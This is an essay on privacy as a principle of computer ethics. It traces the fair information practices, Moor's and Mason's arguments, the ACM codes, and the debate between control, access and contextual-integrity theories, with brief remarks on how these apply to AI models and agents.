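# Privacy as a principle of computer ethics, and what AI systems should know about people

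## Why did computers make privacy an ethical question?

Computer ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral problems computers raise, such as who may copy a program, who is responsible for a machine's mistakes, and what information an organisation may keep about the people it deals with. Privacy is among the oldest of these problems. Engineers and lawmakers in the United States were arguing about it in the 1960s, roughly ten years before anyone taught a course called "computer ethics".

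The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* distinguishes two kinds of privacy. Decisional privacy is the freedom to make one's own intimate choices, such as whether to use contraception, without interference. Informational privacy is protection that limits who can obtain and use information about a person. Someone may be free to choose a medical treatment but lack informational privacy because strangers can read her medical file. Computers mainly affect informational privacy, and by 1997 the philosopher James Moor could write in *Towards a Theory of Privacy in the Information Age* that the word "privacy" on its own typically meant that kind.

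Personal data are information that is or can be linked to an individual. They include a date of birth next to a name, and also a computer's internet address, because someone with the right records can trace it to its user. The data subject is the person the data are about, who often does not hold the data and sometimes does not know they exist.

AI systems now handle personal data on a very large scale. A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. That text includes much that people wrote about themselves and each other. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions for a user, such as reading and answering their email. The privacy rules that people now try to apply to both grew out of a much simpler use of computers, keeping files.

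### What computers did to files

Organisations kept files on people for centuries before they had computers, and for most of that time the effort of using those files limited access to them, as privacy rules do now. A clerk had to know which office held a file, go there, find it and copy it out. Nobody created these obstacles to protect people, but they did so until computers removed them.

Moor called computerized information "greased" because it "moves like lightning and is hard to hold onto". His best example is a pizza order. While living in Edinburgh for a few months, he phoned a pizza shop for the second time, and the person answering already had his address and asked whether he wanted another medium pepperoni and mushroom. The shop had captured his phone number with caller ID and linked it to the details of his first order. Moor thought this was "probably not" an invasion of privacy,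 though he felt mildly indignant. He would have been flattered if a waiter in a good restaurant had remembered his tastes. The shop knew only what he had told it, but he had given those details for one delivery, and the shop had kept them on file, where they were available for any later use.

Computers changed record-keeping in four ways: storage became cheap, search became fast, copying cost almost nothing, and files became easy to merge. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), which an advisory committee wrote for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, shows the effects in practice. For example, converting to computers was expensive, so a manager who had paid for the conversion had a strong incentive to spread the cost by storing as much data as possible.

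Fast search also had the less obvious effect of encouraging officials to screen everyone. The committee traced this through the National Driver Register, a central list of people whose licences some state had denied or withdrawn. Before the Register, a state had to write to every other state to check an applicant, so officials asked only about blatantly suspicious cases. With the Register, checking every applicant took less work than picking out the suspicious ones. The committee called this screening of everybody to find a few "dragnet behavior". The crude automatic matching produced about 5,000 possible hits a day, which manual screening cut to about 500, and the operators estimated that three quarters of those were right. The Register therefore wrongly flagged about 125 people a day, even though no one had misused it, and at least one state made applicants carry the whole burden of proving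 the mistake.

Errors were hard to correct once records had been copied. When a police department sent an arrest report to the FBI's National Crime Information Center, any qualified user of the system could read it, and in some states so could employers and licensing boards. If the department later reported how the case had ended, the Center had no way to reach everyone who had already seen the arrest report.

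The committee was less alarmed than the newspapers about the merging of records. It judged that almost no organisation outside government could yet compile dossiers from unrelated systems, because the files had incompatible structures and no common identifier. It still opposed letting the Social Security number become a universal key to everybody's records, because that would make uncontrolled linking more likely.

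### Ware's session and the five principles

Willis Ware, the chairman of that committee, had come to privacy from computer security. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, and in April 1967 he chaired a session on security and privacy at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. The session was a response to time-sharing, a new practice in which several people used one machine at once, many of them from distant terminals, so one user's information could leak to another. According to Misa, in *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)*, practitioners and historians widely regard the session and a 1970 report that bears Ware's name as the origin of computer security as a field.

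In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) used "security" for systems that handled classified defence information and "privacy" for systems that handled any other sensitive information, including a company's trade secrets, which is a broader meaning than the word suggests today. Ware argued that both needed much the same technical precautions, such as memory protection, passwords and control over who opens which file. But military systems also had fixed categories of information, federal rules, trained users and a security officer responsible for the whole arrangement. Outside the military there might be no common authority over the users, an incomplete legal framework, and "perhaps not even a code of ethics among users", so a designer could not count on their good will. Ware also saw that the danger grew with volume, since a few names from a personnel file might be harmless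 even if the complete file was not.

Ware proposed an engineering trade-off to decide how much protection a private system should have. The information's value to an outsider determines how much he will spend to get it, and its value to the owner determines how much the owner will pay to guard it. This is sensible for trade secrets. But when the files are about people, the "owner" is the organisation with the computer, and the person described in the file has no say in how much protection is enough.

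Concern for the data subject came a few years later. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of HEW, worried that agencies might misuse the personal information they held, as Ware (2000) recalled, and Congress had been discussing whether the Social Security number should become a universal identifier. Richardson appointed a committee of officials, lawyers, managers, state legislators and academics, which began meeting in 1972. One member was Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist whose 1960s program ELIZA had imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. Most members felt no urgency at first, and some expected better access controls to solve the problem. They changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

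The central finding of the 1973 US government report *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* was that computers had made it far easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. The report compared this with life in a small town, where people have less privacy than in a city but know who is talking about them and can hold those people to account. A person with a file in a distant computer may not know that the file exists and cannot reach the strangers who consult it. On this view, how much others know about a person matters less than whether that person can do anything about it.

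The remedy was a set of five principles, which the committee wanted Congress to enact as a "Code of Fair Information Practice":

- Nobody may run a system of records about people whose very existence is secret.
- A person must have a way to find out what a record contains about them and how its keeper uses it.
- A person must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
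- A person must have a way to correct or amend a record about them.
- An organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on identifiable records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

None of the five principles forbids an organisation to collect any particular kind of data, and the committee conceded that its formula gave no basis for deciding in advance which data anyone should record. It proposed procedures instead, enforced through criminal penalties, civil damages and suits by individuals. It rejected a federal agency to license every system as too costly and complicated. It also declined to give people full control of their records. It quoted the legal scholars Alan Westin and Charles Fried, who had defined privacy as control over information about oneself, but objected that a record usually serves both the organisation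 and the person it describes. The committee thought that person should share in decisions about the record rather than make them alone.

Two of the committee's points look stronger now than they did then. It counted as personal data anything that gives a clear basis for inferring something about a person, even a record of attendance at a meeting. It also said that, contrary to common belief, outsiders breaking in were a smaller problem than "'authorized' access for 'unauthorized' purposes", since most leaks seemed to come from employees who took bribes or did favours for friends.

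Ware credited the report with providing the foundation for the US Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies. Other countries built on the same principles. In *Fair Information Practices*, Gellman (2025) describes them as the policy underlying many national privacy laws and says there has been international agreement on them since the late 1970s.

### Policy vacuums and Mason's four issues

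The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with founding the field in the late 1940s without naming it. The name came from Walter Maner, a philosopher at Old Dominion University in Virginia, who noticed in 1976 that the cases in his medical ethics course changed in nature when they involved computers. He thought some of the problems were wholly new. His colleague Deborah Johnson disagreed, holding that computers only gave old problems "a new twist".

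Privacy is a good case for testing their disagreement, and the most useful tool for doing so came from Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?* Moor defined the field as analyzing the nature and social impact of computer technology, and formulating and justifying policies for its ethical use. He argued that a typical problem arises from a policy vacuum. Computers are "logically malleable", meaning people can shape them to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between. Computers therefore keep giving people new options, and for many of these no rule exists or the existing rules fit badly. Often there is also a conceptual vacuum, because it is unclear what the new thing is. Stealing an office computer creates neither vacuum, because it is clearly theft and existing rules cover it.

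There was no established custom for whether the pizza shop could keep a caller's order, because no shop could have kept everyone's orders usefully before. It was also unclear whether a remembered order is a private matter. This partly supports Maner. People have long worried about strangers knowing their business, but rules written for gossip or letters don't settle whether a shop may keep orders, and whoever writes the new rule must first decide what privacy is meant to protect.

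Moor also gave a reason why such vacuums go unnoticed. Most of what a computer does is invisible to the people it affects, so an employer can monitor work at a terminal or read electronic mail without leaving any sign. As a programmer at Dartmouth College in the early 1970s, Moor realised that he could record what students were doing on the shared mainframe without their knowledge. He asked the college to require a warning, and it agreed. In the interview for SIGCAS's *Making A Difference Award (2003)*, he said this was the start of Dartmouth's first detailed code of computer ethics.

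Still, privacy takes up little room in the 1985 essay. Its worked example of a conceptual vacuum is software ownership, and privacy appears under invisible abuse, alongside the case of a programmer who stole fractions of a cent from bank accounts. Richard Mason's *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age* (1986), addressed to people who build information systems for organisations, listed privacy first among its four issues. The others were accuracy (who answers for errors in information), property (who owns it) and accessibility (who has a right to obtain it). Under property, Mason already raised a question about AI. Expert systems of the time were built by extracting knowledge from skilled people and putting it into software, and he asked how those people should be paid for it.

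Mason's argument about privacy starts from the combination of facts. A person may freely let one institution hold fact A about her and another hold fact B, and regret neither decision. That does not mean she has agreed to let anyone hold both, because she gave each permission to a particular institution, and neither permission covers a third party that joins the files. The combination can also reveal something that neither fact reveals alone.

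He illustrated it with a story that was circulating in the early 1970s and that, he admitted, had probably been exaggerated in the retelling. Programmers at the city of Chicago's computer centre began matching the tapes of different departments by name and identity number. They found well-paid city employees with unpaid parking fines, and then found some employees' names in the files of the alcohol and drug abuse programme. Nobody could say who had authorised the search. The payroll office may know who works for the city, and the clinic must know whom it treats, but combining their lists shows an employer which of its staff are in treatment.

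The number of ways to combine files grows much faster than the number of files. Mason cited an estimate that the average American had 17 files in federal agencies, which make 136 possible pairs and more than 131,000 combinations of two or more. No one could ask the subject about each combination, so rules that govern one file at a time don't solve this problem. In 1966, in a passage Mason quoted, Representative Frank Horton of New York had warned that the scattering of records was one of the most practical safeguards people had, and that a central data bank would remove it completely.

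By 1986 agencies were matching files on a large scale. Massachusetts had sent tapes of welfare recipients' Social Security numbers to 117 banks and found some 1,600 people who might have more savings than the rules allowed. Another match found 46,860 federal and military employees and retirees with delinquent student loans. Mason's argument shows that permission to hold separate records is not permission to combine them. These cases are the best objection to treating his argument as a ban on matching, because some people's reasons for keeping their records apart deserve no protection. Mason himself granted that matching uncovers criminals and identifies people who need services. Whether some justification other than permission is enough has to be decided case by case.

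### What the profession asked of its members

Ware worried in 1967 that users might lack even a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computing professionals, has since included privacy in its own code. Principle 1.7 of the code that ACM (1992) adopted directed members to collect only the necessary personal information, to set and enforce periods for keeping and disposing of it, to let people review and correct their records, and not to use information gathered for one purpose for another without consent. Most of these rules come directly from the five principles of 1973, but the limit on how much is collected is firmer than anything in them. Principle 1.7 also banned monitoring users' email without their permission or a genuine need in running the system.

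Privacy is principle 1.6 in the ACM (2018) code, which keeps the limits on amount, retention and reuse from the code of 26 years earlier but drops the specific words about electronic mail. The additions reflect changes in practice since then. Members should obtain informed consent for automatic data collection, let people delete their data as well as correct them, and take precautions against re-identification, which means working out who is behind data that carry no name. They should also take special care when merging collections, Mason's "A and B", because merging can undo the privacy protections of the originals.

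A fictional case in the ACM's booklet shows how easily a careful team can miss the privacy risk of combining data. A medical researcher builds a tool that links anonymised genetic test results, a public database of anonymised diagnoses and public social media posts. The ethics board approves because all the data is anonymous or public and every user has opted in. The ACM argues that people who opt into such data sets could not be expected to foresee this use, and that releasing the tool might reveal who they are.

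The rule on access, principle 2.8 in both codes, changed as well. In 1992 members could use computing resources only when authorised, and could not enter someone else's system or data files without permission. The 2018 version adds an exception for access "compelled by the public good", with shutting down malicious software as the example. It also adds that a system being publicly accessible does not by itself imply authorisation. The ACM wrote the rule for people, and it applies somewhat awkwardly to software that reads the open web in bulk or acts inside someone's accounts on a loosely worded instruction.

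By 1997 Moor thought that probably no ethical problem in computing was more paradigmatic than privacy, and many people in the field would go further and say that control over personal information is foundational to computer ethics. As history, this holds up fairly well, although Moor's own 1985 essay developed much of its argument with software ownership as its main example. As philosophy, it claims much more. It implies that control is what privacy protects, and that privacy matters in its own right, not only because it serves values such as security or autonomy. It also has a practical implication. If control is what matters, then consent, limits on data and authorisation should still secure it when the record keeper is a language model or an AI agent.

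## What does it mean to control information about yourself?

Whether control over personal information is foundational to computer ethics depends on what control is, and on whether losing privacy means losing control. Scholars have argued about both questions since the late 1960s. In *Conceptualizing Privacy* (2002), the law professor Daniel Solove collected complaints from scholars who had tried to answer them. Arthur Miller found privacy "exasperatingly vague and evanescent", and Julie Inness thought the discussion was in a state of "chaos".

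The definition of privacy affects who counts as having lost it. Suppose an intelligence agency stores the phone records of a whole country, and its analysts open one record in a million. Everyone in the country has lost some privacy if privacy means control over one's information, but almost nobody has if it depends on what other people find out.

Philosophers test such definitions by describing a situation in which most people would agree that someone has or lacks privacy, then checking whether the definition leads to the same conclusion. They also try to distinguish whether a person has privacy from whether anyone has violated her right to it. A hiker who meets a stranger in an empty valley has less privacy than she had a minute earlier, but the stranger has done nothing wrong.

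### Privacy as control

In the best-known version of the control account, Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) describes privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. Charles Fried argued in 1968 that privacy is "the control we have over information about ourselves", and not just the absence of that information from other people's minds. For Fried, a person with privacy can grant access as well as deny it. Tavani (2007), in *Philosophical Theories of Privacy*, thinks this attention to choice may be the control account's most important insight. A patient exercises this control, for example, when she tells her doctor something she keeps from her sister.

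Before Westin, the standard American definition of privacy was the "right to be let alone", from an 1890 article by the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, describe the move to Westin's definition as a step from "no access" to "no access without permission". They analyse privacy using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's classification of rights. A claim is a right that puts a duty on somebody else, and a power is an ability to change other people's rights and duties. In those terms, Westin's definition combines a claim that others stay ignorant of certain facts with a power to release any of those people from that duty.

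A person might want to control at least three things about their information. A woman at a pharmacy, for example, may want to control disclosure, which is whether the pharmacist learns what medicine she takes. She may also want to control use, so that he checks her prescriptions for dangerous combinations but does not send her advertisements, and onward flow, so that he does not tell her neighbour. Westin's wording fits disclosure best. Miller (1971) focused on onward flow, defining privacy as the ability to control the "circulation" of information about oneself. Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2024) gives a broader definition, in which each person should decide whether to disclose personal data, to whom, when, how and under which conditions. The word "conditions" covers use and onward flow. Birnhack sees the fair information practices as the way to implement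 this idea, but grants that in practice people have little control over their data, especially against companies whose business depends on it.

It is also unclear how much control privacy requires. In Tavani's example, an acquaintance sees a shopper in a grocery store. The shopper can't control whether the acquaintance knows where she shops, but most people would not call that a failure of privacy. No one can buy much without giving the seller some details, either. Total control is therefore too strict a requirement, and Tavani complains that control theorists seldom say how much control is enough or which kinds of information it should cover.

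A more damaging objection is that a person can lose control of information without anyone learning it. The philosopher Kevin Macnish made this point in 2018 with a story that Mainz (2021) quotes in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*. Someone leaves a diary on a table in a coffee shop and returns half an hour later to find a stranger holding it. The stranger has kept it shut and made sure that nobody else could read it. The owner had no control over the diary for that half hour, but Macnish thinks the owner lost no privacy because nobody read it. He explains the owner's initial panic as fear that a loss had occurred.

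Judith Jarvis Thomson had made a similar point in 1975. If my neighbour invents a device that sees through walls, I lose control over who can look at me as soon as it works, since closing the door no longer helps. But he does not violate my right to privacy until he points it at my house. Menges observes in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?* that the bulk collection of internet and phone data that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 has the same structure on a much larger scale. The American and British agencies could easily have read any particular person's data, but they never read most people's.

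Fried's idea that privacy includes the ability to give others access to information about yourself also has a problem. Steve Matthews imagines a man who loses his voice just as he is about to tell his friends about his love life. He can't give them access to that information, but it would be odd to say he has less privacy.

### Privacy as limited access

On the access account, privacy is limited access by others to a person or to information about them. In a 1980 *Yale Law Journal* article, Ruth Gavison described "perfect privacy" as an ideal limit in which nobody has any information about a person or physical access to her. People have privacy to the extent that they approach this limit. Macnish, Lundgren and others have since defended versions of the account.

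The control and access accounts differ on when Anna has privacy about a fact in relation to another person, Ben. On the control account, in David Matheson's version, which Mainz uses, she has it if and only if she controls whether Ben knows the fact. On the access account, she has it if and only if Ben does not actually access the fact. Both accounts make privacy relative to the fact and the observer, so Anna may have complete privacy about her health in relation to her employer and none in relation to her sister. Privacy can also come in degrees, since several philosophers hold that Ben diminishes Anna's privacy a little if he forms a well-founded belief about her that falls short of knowledge.

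The access account gives the expected answer about the diary, the X-ray device and the unread phone records, which is that nobody lost any privacy because nobody learned anything. It has more trouble with people who talk freely. A man who tells everyone he meets all about his marriage, his debts and his illnesses has almost no privacy left on this account, although nobody has wronged him. Critics take this as a sign that the account confuses privacy with secrecy. Tavani objects that it underestimates choice, because a person with privacy can decide to let others know things. He also doubts that someone stranded alone on an island, who has perfect privacy by Gavison's standard, has privacy in any meaningful sense.

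The distinction between losing privacy and having it violated answers most of this. The talkative man has lost privacy, but he chose to give it up, as a generous man gives away money, and he has no complaint against the people he told. William Parent defined privacy as the condition in which others don't have undocumented personal knowledge about a person. He thought it natural to say that the talkative man has lost privacy, because people do choose to give up privacy and a definition should allow for that.

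If the access account describes only a condition that people can have or lack, however, we cannot use it alone to decide which losses are wrongs. The account also makes it hard to criticise merely collecting information as a privacy matter. Mainz considers a case in which Smith taps Jones's telephone while Jones is away for months and nobody uses the phone. Smith learns only that the phone is idle. Mainz thinks it more intuitive to call this an attempted violation than a violation. That seems reasonable for one neighbour and one phone, but less satisfying for a permanent archive of everybody's calls, where the attempt never ends. The account also leaves open whether anyone has gained access when a computer program scans the archive and no human looks.

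### Can the control account be repaired?

In 2020, Björn Lundgren combined the diary and the talkative man into a dilemma for the control account. Each case has an easy answer on its own, but he argues that the two answers are inconsistent.

If control means deciding for oneself what to tell, a talkative man who tells the whole town his business has exercised it perfectly. The control account then implies that he still has full privacy. A control theorist can reply that privacy depends on how much control he has left. Once he has told people, he can no longer stop them from repeating it, so his privacy has decreased.

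But by the same reasoning the diary's owner lost privacy in the coffee shop, because for half an hour she could not have stopped anyone from reading it. To avoid that, the control theorist might say that a person keeps her privacy as long as others respect that she should have control, as the stranger did. Lundgren imagines a couple who accidentally leave a webcam on and stream an intimate evening to a large audience. If every viewer respects that the couple should have control, the revised definition implies that they have lost no privacy, which is absurd. The revision handles the diary case but brings back the difficulty about disclosure, so Lundgren concludes that privacy is limited access. He adds that a right to privacy must be a right to whatever privacy is, so it cannot be a right to control either.

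Leonhard Menges replied that control need not mean having a choice. Theories of free will use the word in another sense. John Locke described a man who gladly stays in a room to talk to a friend, not knowing that the door is locked. He could not have left, but staying was still his own doing. Menges calls this source control. *Three Control Views on Privacy* states the view that a person has privacy about some information if she is the right kind of source of its flow to others, should it flow at all.

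This account handles all three cases without adjustment. The diary's owner keeps her privacy because no information flowed. The couple with the webcam lose theirs because they did not decide to stream anything. The talkative man loses none because he did the telling himself. Menges accepts this last result and supports it with a real example. In a public lecture in 2015, the philosopher Peter Railton spoke about his own depression, hoping to make it easier for others to seek help. Menges finds it sensible to say that Railton shared something private with his profession, and far from obvious that he ended up with less privacy. Menges does not settle what makes someone the "right kind" of source, which might depend on what the person wants or believes, or on how she responds to reasons.

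Mainz objected with a thought experiment. The citizens of a town live in brick houses, and outsiders are tapping their phones against their will. The citizens then all choose to move into houses of thin, transparent glass, knowing that anyone in the street will be able to see and hear everything inside. The outsiders stop tapping and watch and listen from the street instead. Since the information now flows by the citizens' own choice, source control implies that the move has *increased* their privacy.

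That counts heavily against source control as an account of *having* privacy, but less against it as an account of when someone has been wronged. The citizens had a complaint against the wiretappers but have none against the people in the street. Source control explains exactly this difference, which suggests that Menges has described something important, though whether it should be called privacy is disputed.

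Mainz's own proposal is modeled on political theories of freedom. Roughly, a person has negative control over a fact about herself in relation to someone else if she doesn't voluntarily tell him and he either doesn't try to find it out or tries and fails. This gives the answers Mainz wants in every standard case. The diary stays private because the stranger didn't try to read it, and the talkative man has lost privacy because he chose to tell. But in each case, losing negative control comes with someone gaining access. Mainz concludes that the only version of the control account that survives the counterexamples amounts to the access account.

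If two definitions agree about every case, the cases cannot show which one explains the verdicts, so the collapse shows less than it first seems to. Mainz says only that an access theorist is free to insist that access explains them, and a control theorist could insist that control does. In *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, Lundgren (2021) tried to explain the appeal of control within an access theory. In *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2022) conceded that Lundgren and Lauritz Munch had found genuine counterexamples to the definition of negative control, but they kept the idea and offered a new account of how privacy relates to the right to privacy.

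So the access account better describes privacy as a condition, while the control account better explains why people object when others take information from them. Neither helps much in deciding which flows of information a society should allow.

### Zones and the tax employee

Moor begins his theory of privacy by separating natural from normative privacy. Someone exploring a cave alone has natural privacy because rock and darkness keep others from seeing her. If another caver turns up, she loses that privacy, but he has not invaded it. A consultation with a doctor has normative privacy because ethical, legal or conventional norms protect the patient from intrusion, interference and access to information. If an outsider listens in, the patient loses privacy, and the outsider has also invaded it.

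Dag Elgesem objected that on this theory everybody always has some privacy, since billions of people have no physical access to any given person, so the theory can't separate private situations from public ones. Tavani, who developed the theory with Moor, answers that norms determine which situations are private, regardless of how many people lack physical access.

Moor called his theory a version of the restricted access view, and he had a practical reason for not basing it on control. He agreed that it is highly desirable for people to control information about themselves, but said that in a highly computerised culture "this is simply impossible", because personal information is constantly sliding through computer systems around the world. This is a weak argument about what privacy *is*. If privacy were control, people's lack of control would show that they have little privacy, which is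 just what many people fear. Menges, following the legal scholar Anita Allen, separates the question of whether the control account fits the concept from whether people can actually exercise control. Moor's argument is much stronger as policy advice. If individuals can't follow their data around the world, rules have to make sure that the right people, and only they, have access at the right time.

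Moor therefore proposed zones of privacy, with different levels of access for different people. In a computerised hospital, physicians can open medical records that secretaries cannot, but they generally don't see billing records, and some may not see notes of psychiatric interviews. In this theory, privacy depends on the situation, so the same type of information can be private in one place and public in another. Private colleges in the United States keep professors' salaries confidential, while some state colleges publish them because taxpayers pay them. Moor thought both policies defensible.

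His best example is an employee of the US Internal Revenue Service who processes a film star's tax return. The employee does not invade the star's privacy, because he is doing his job. If he calls up the same return after hours just to browse, he violates her privacy, although he may learn nothing new.

Neither of the simpler accounts handles this case well. On the access account, the second reading does not reduce the star's privacy if the employee already knows every figure. The control account has a different problem, because the law required her to file the return and so she had no choice about either reading. A control theorist could say that she is entitled to control over use, but the tax agency's rules limited the use. The case is realistic, given what the 1973 committee had found about leaks by insiders.

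In another of Moor's cases, a couple in a crowded restaurant begin to argue and end up shouting about their sexual problems in excruciating detail, within hearing of the other diners. Eventually a waiter who thinks he can help asks whether they would like his advice, and they reply in unison, "No, it's a private matter."

The couple's reply is ridiculous if privacy depends only on what other people know. Moor argued that it makes sense because a private situation can block information from coming in as well as going out, and the couple did not want any from the waiter. He added that some cultures require certain activities to take place in private, partly to protect everyone else, and the other diners had a complaint too. Arguably, the couple were defending a different kind of privacy, since advice on one's marriage is closer to interference with decisions than to a leak of information. Moor's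 definition covers intrusion and interference as well as access to information, so he did not need to decide which kind was at stake. But the tax employee's case shows more clearly what informational privacy is.

Control still has a role in the theory, which Tavani calls the restricted access/limited control theory. The theory defines privacy in terms of protection, and treats control as part of the reason for that protection and a way to manage it. People need enough control to choose situations that offer the level of access they want, waive a restriction by consent, and see and correct their records. Moor kept the word "control" in his own name for the theory because he thought good policy should give people as much informed consent as is realistic.

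Moor's theory depends heavily on who draws the zones, so he laid down rules for drawing them. His Publicity Principle requires the rules of a private situation to be clear and known to the people they affect. A second principle permits a breach only when it is very likely to cause so much less harm than it prevents that an impartial person would allow it in all similar cases. A third requires any such exception to become a public part of the rules. In his example, a hospital promises to keep a predictive genetic test out of the patient's ordinary medical file. New research then shows that she must have passed on a devastating disease to her children, and that doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Moor thought the hospital should tell her adult children despite the agreement, and then tell future patients that it makes this exception.

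Publicity alone doesn't make a rule fair. In Moor's example, an employee who knows that the employer can read staff email can look for another job by some other means. The warning helps the employee, but the employer is still reading the email. Tavani goes further and requires that the people affected be able to debate whether a situation should be private. For data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records, this means that online businesses must tell customers about the practice and its possible effects, and get their explicit consent. In *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, a tribute written after Moor's death, Tavani (2025) still considers the theory underappreciated and recommends it to people working on the ethics of AI.

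### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity also starts from norms, but takes them from existing social settings, such as medicine, education, friendship and commerce. Each setting has expectations about who may share what information with whom. In her view, privacy is respected when information is shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. She set out the theory in a 2004 law review article and at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010).

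A full description of a flow includes the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. The condition might be that the recipient keeps the information confidential, that the subject has agreed, that the law compels the transfer, or that both sides share information with each other. If any of these five elements changes, the result is a different flow, and a norm that permitted the original may not permit it.

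Suppose a woman's family doctor diagnoses multiple sclerosis and refers her to a neurologist. The doctor is the sender, the neurologist is the recipient, the woman is the data subject, the type of information is a diagnosis, and the condition is that the doctor shares it in confidence for her treatment. The referral fits the norms of medicine. Nobody has wronged her, even though she may never read the referral letter and one more person now knows about her illness.

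The neurologist's office then sends the same diagnosis to her employer. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient is now someone who can dismiss her, and the information is no longer shared in confidence for treatment. The transfer violates contextual integrity even if the employer does nothing with the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this part of the theory to discrimination, since information given for health care can take on a different meaning and do damage in a commercial setting.

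Other changes make the flow acceptable again. If the woman tells her manager about the diagnosis herself, to ask for shorter days, the sender and the condition are different. If the doctor certifies that she can't work for two weeks but leaves out the reason, the type of information is different, and the employer gets what it needs to arrange cover. Asking whether she controls the information, or whether few people know it, would not separate the good flows from the bad one as precisely. Nissenbaum, quoted by Menges, objected that control views do not give "sufficiently finely tuned responses" to the problems that new technical systems raise.

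The theory also covers information that is not secret. Tavani reports that Nissenbaum rejected two common assumptions, that no privacy norms apply to public information and that a collection of facts can't violate privacy if none of the facts does so alone. Mason's example of facts A and B had already cast doubt on the second assumption. In Nissenbaum's terms, joining the two facts creates a new flow with a new recipient.

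Markovich and colleagues give the example of a man who might happily state his HIV status on a dating app, even one open to everybody. That permission does not extend to recruiters and insurance companies. In 2021, the dating app Grindr was fined 6.2 million euros, after a complaint from the Norwegian Consumer Council, for what Markovich and colleagues regard as this kind of violation.

One worry about contextual integrity is that existing norms may be bad. If doctors in some place customarily tell a husband about his wife's illness without asking her, the disclosure fits the norms of that setting, and a theory that approves of it for that reason is wrong. Norms can also block disclosures that ought to happen. If a profession's norm is to keep quiet about colleagues' mistakes, contextual integrity seems to imply that its members should do so.

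Nissenbaum saw this problem and argued that existing norms should be presumed right, but that a better practice can override them. When a new practice breaks a norm, she compares the old and new flows of information, first by their effects on the interests of the people involved and on general values such as fairness and freedom, and then by how well each serves the purposes of the setting. Medicine exists to make people well, and patients who expect their doctor to tell others about their symptoms will hide them. A new rule requiring the wife's permission therefore serves medicine better than the custom of telling husbands about their wives' health.

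The reply is convincing, but it changes what the theory does. With the five parameters, we can identify that a flow has changed and exactly how. Whether the change is wrong depends on arguments about interests, values and purposes, and people who disagree about the purpose of a school or a police force will disagree about which information flows are acceptable there. Contextual integrity is therefore better at finding possible violations than at deciding whether a change is wrong in hard cases.

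New technology raises the opposite problem, which Moor called a policy vacuum: there may be no norm at all. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argued that most of what people do online belongs to some older activity, so the internet is not a separate setting with its own rules. An online bank, for example, should begin with the norms that already bind banks. This advice works well for banks but is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that helps the same person with her taxes, her illness and her divorce, because one program then has to handle several settings. Still, the five parameters are concrete enough that researchers have turned them into tests for AI models.

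The table applies each account to three of the cases.

| Account | Diary that the stranger never opened | Man who freely tells everyone everything | Tax employee who browses a return he has already processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, as choice | Privacy reduced for half an hour, on the usual reading | Privacy intact if only disclosure counts, and reduced if onward flow counts too | No clear difference from the first reading, unless control extends to use |
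| Source control | Privacy intact, since nothing flowed | Privacy intact, since he is the source | Privacy reduced, though perhaps by the first reading as well, since the law forced the star to file |
| Access | Privacy intact, since nobody read it | Privacy lost, without any wrong | No further loss if he learns nothing new |
| Restricted access/limited control | Privacy intact | Privacy lost but not invaded | Privacy invaded, because he is outside the situation in which he may look |
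| Contextual integrity | No violation, since nothing flowed | No violation if the telling fits the setting, but listeners who pass it on may commit one | Violation, because the condition of official duty is missing |

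## Is privacy a basic value, or does it serve other values?

Someone who calls control over personal information "foundational" to computer ethics may mean any of four things. They may mean that privacy was among the first problems the field took up, which is largely true. They may mean that privacy is good in itself, as happiness is, so nobody needs a further reason to want it. They may mean that other good things, such as friendship or political freedom, depend on privacy. Or they may mean that privacy takes priority, so that a hospital or a police force has to put someone's privacy ahead of its own aims when the two conflict.

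Whether privacy is valuable for its own sake is a separate question from how important it is. Health depends on clean water, but hardly anyone wants clean water for its own sake. A person may love music for its own sake and still switch it off when the baby is asleep. Moor illustrated the difference between means and ends with a computer, which is good as a means, and the joy of using it, which is good in itself. Almost everyone agrees that privacy is good as a means, but Moor pointed out that toothpicks are too. A serious defence of privacy has to show that it leads to something very important, or that it is more than a means.

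### Relationships and autonomy

In 1975, a single issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published articles on privacy by Judith Jarvis Thomson, Thomas Scanlon and James Rachels. In the introduction to *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, Véliz (2024) connects the timing with the Watergate scandal and the Senate's investigation of the American intelligence agencies. She suggests that philosophers had seldom thought about privacy while it worked for most people.

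*Why Privacy Is Important* (Rachels, 1975) begins with cases in which exposure does obvious damage. The chess champion Bobby Fischer would be at a disadvantage if his opponent could watch him analyse an adjourned game, and many people would be embarrassed if someone saw what they do when they think they are alone. But most of what people do is neither competitive nor embarrassing, and they still want some privacy for it.

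Rachels argued that people behave differently with different people, and that these differences are part of what makes one relationship a friendship and another a business connection. Two close friends talking freely will change their manner when a casual acquaintance joins them. If an acquaintance were always there, they could never behave as close friends do. Privacy lets people decide who sees which side of them, and so have different kinds of relationships. On this view, someone can reasonably object when her employer learns even harmless details of her home life.

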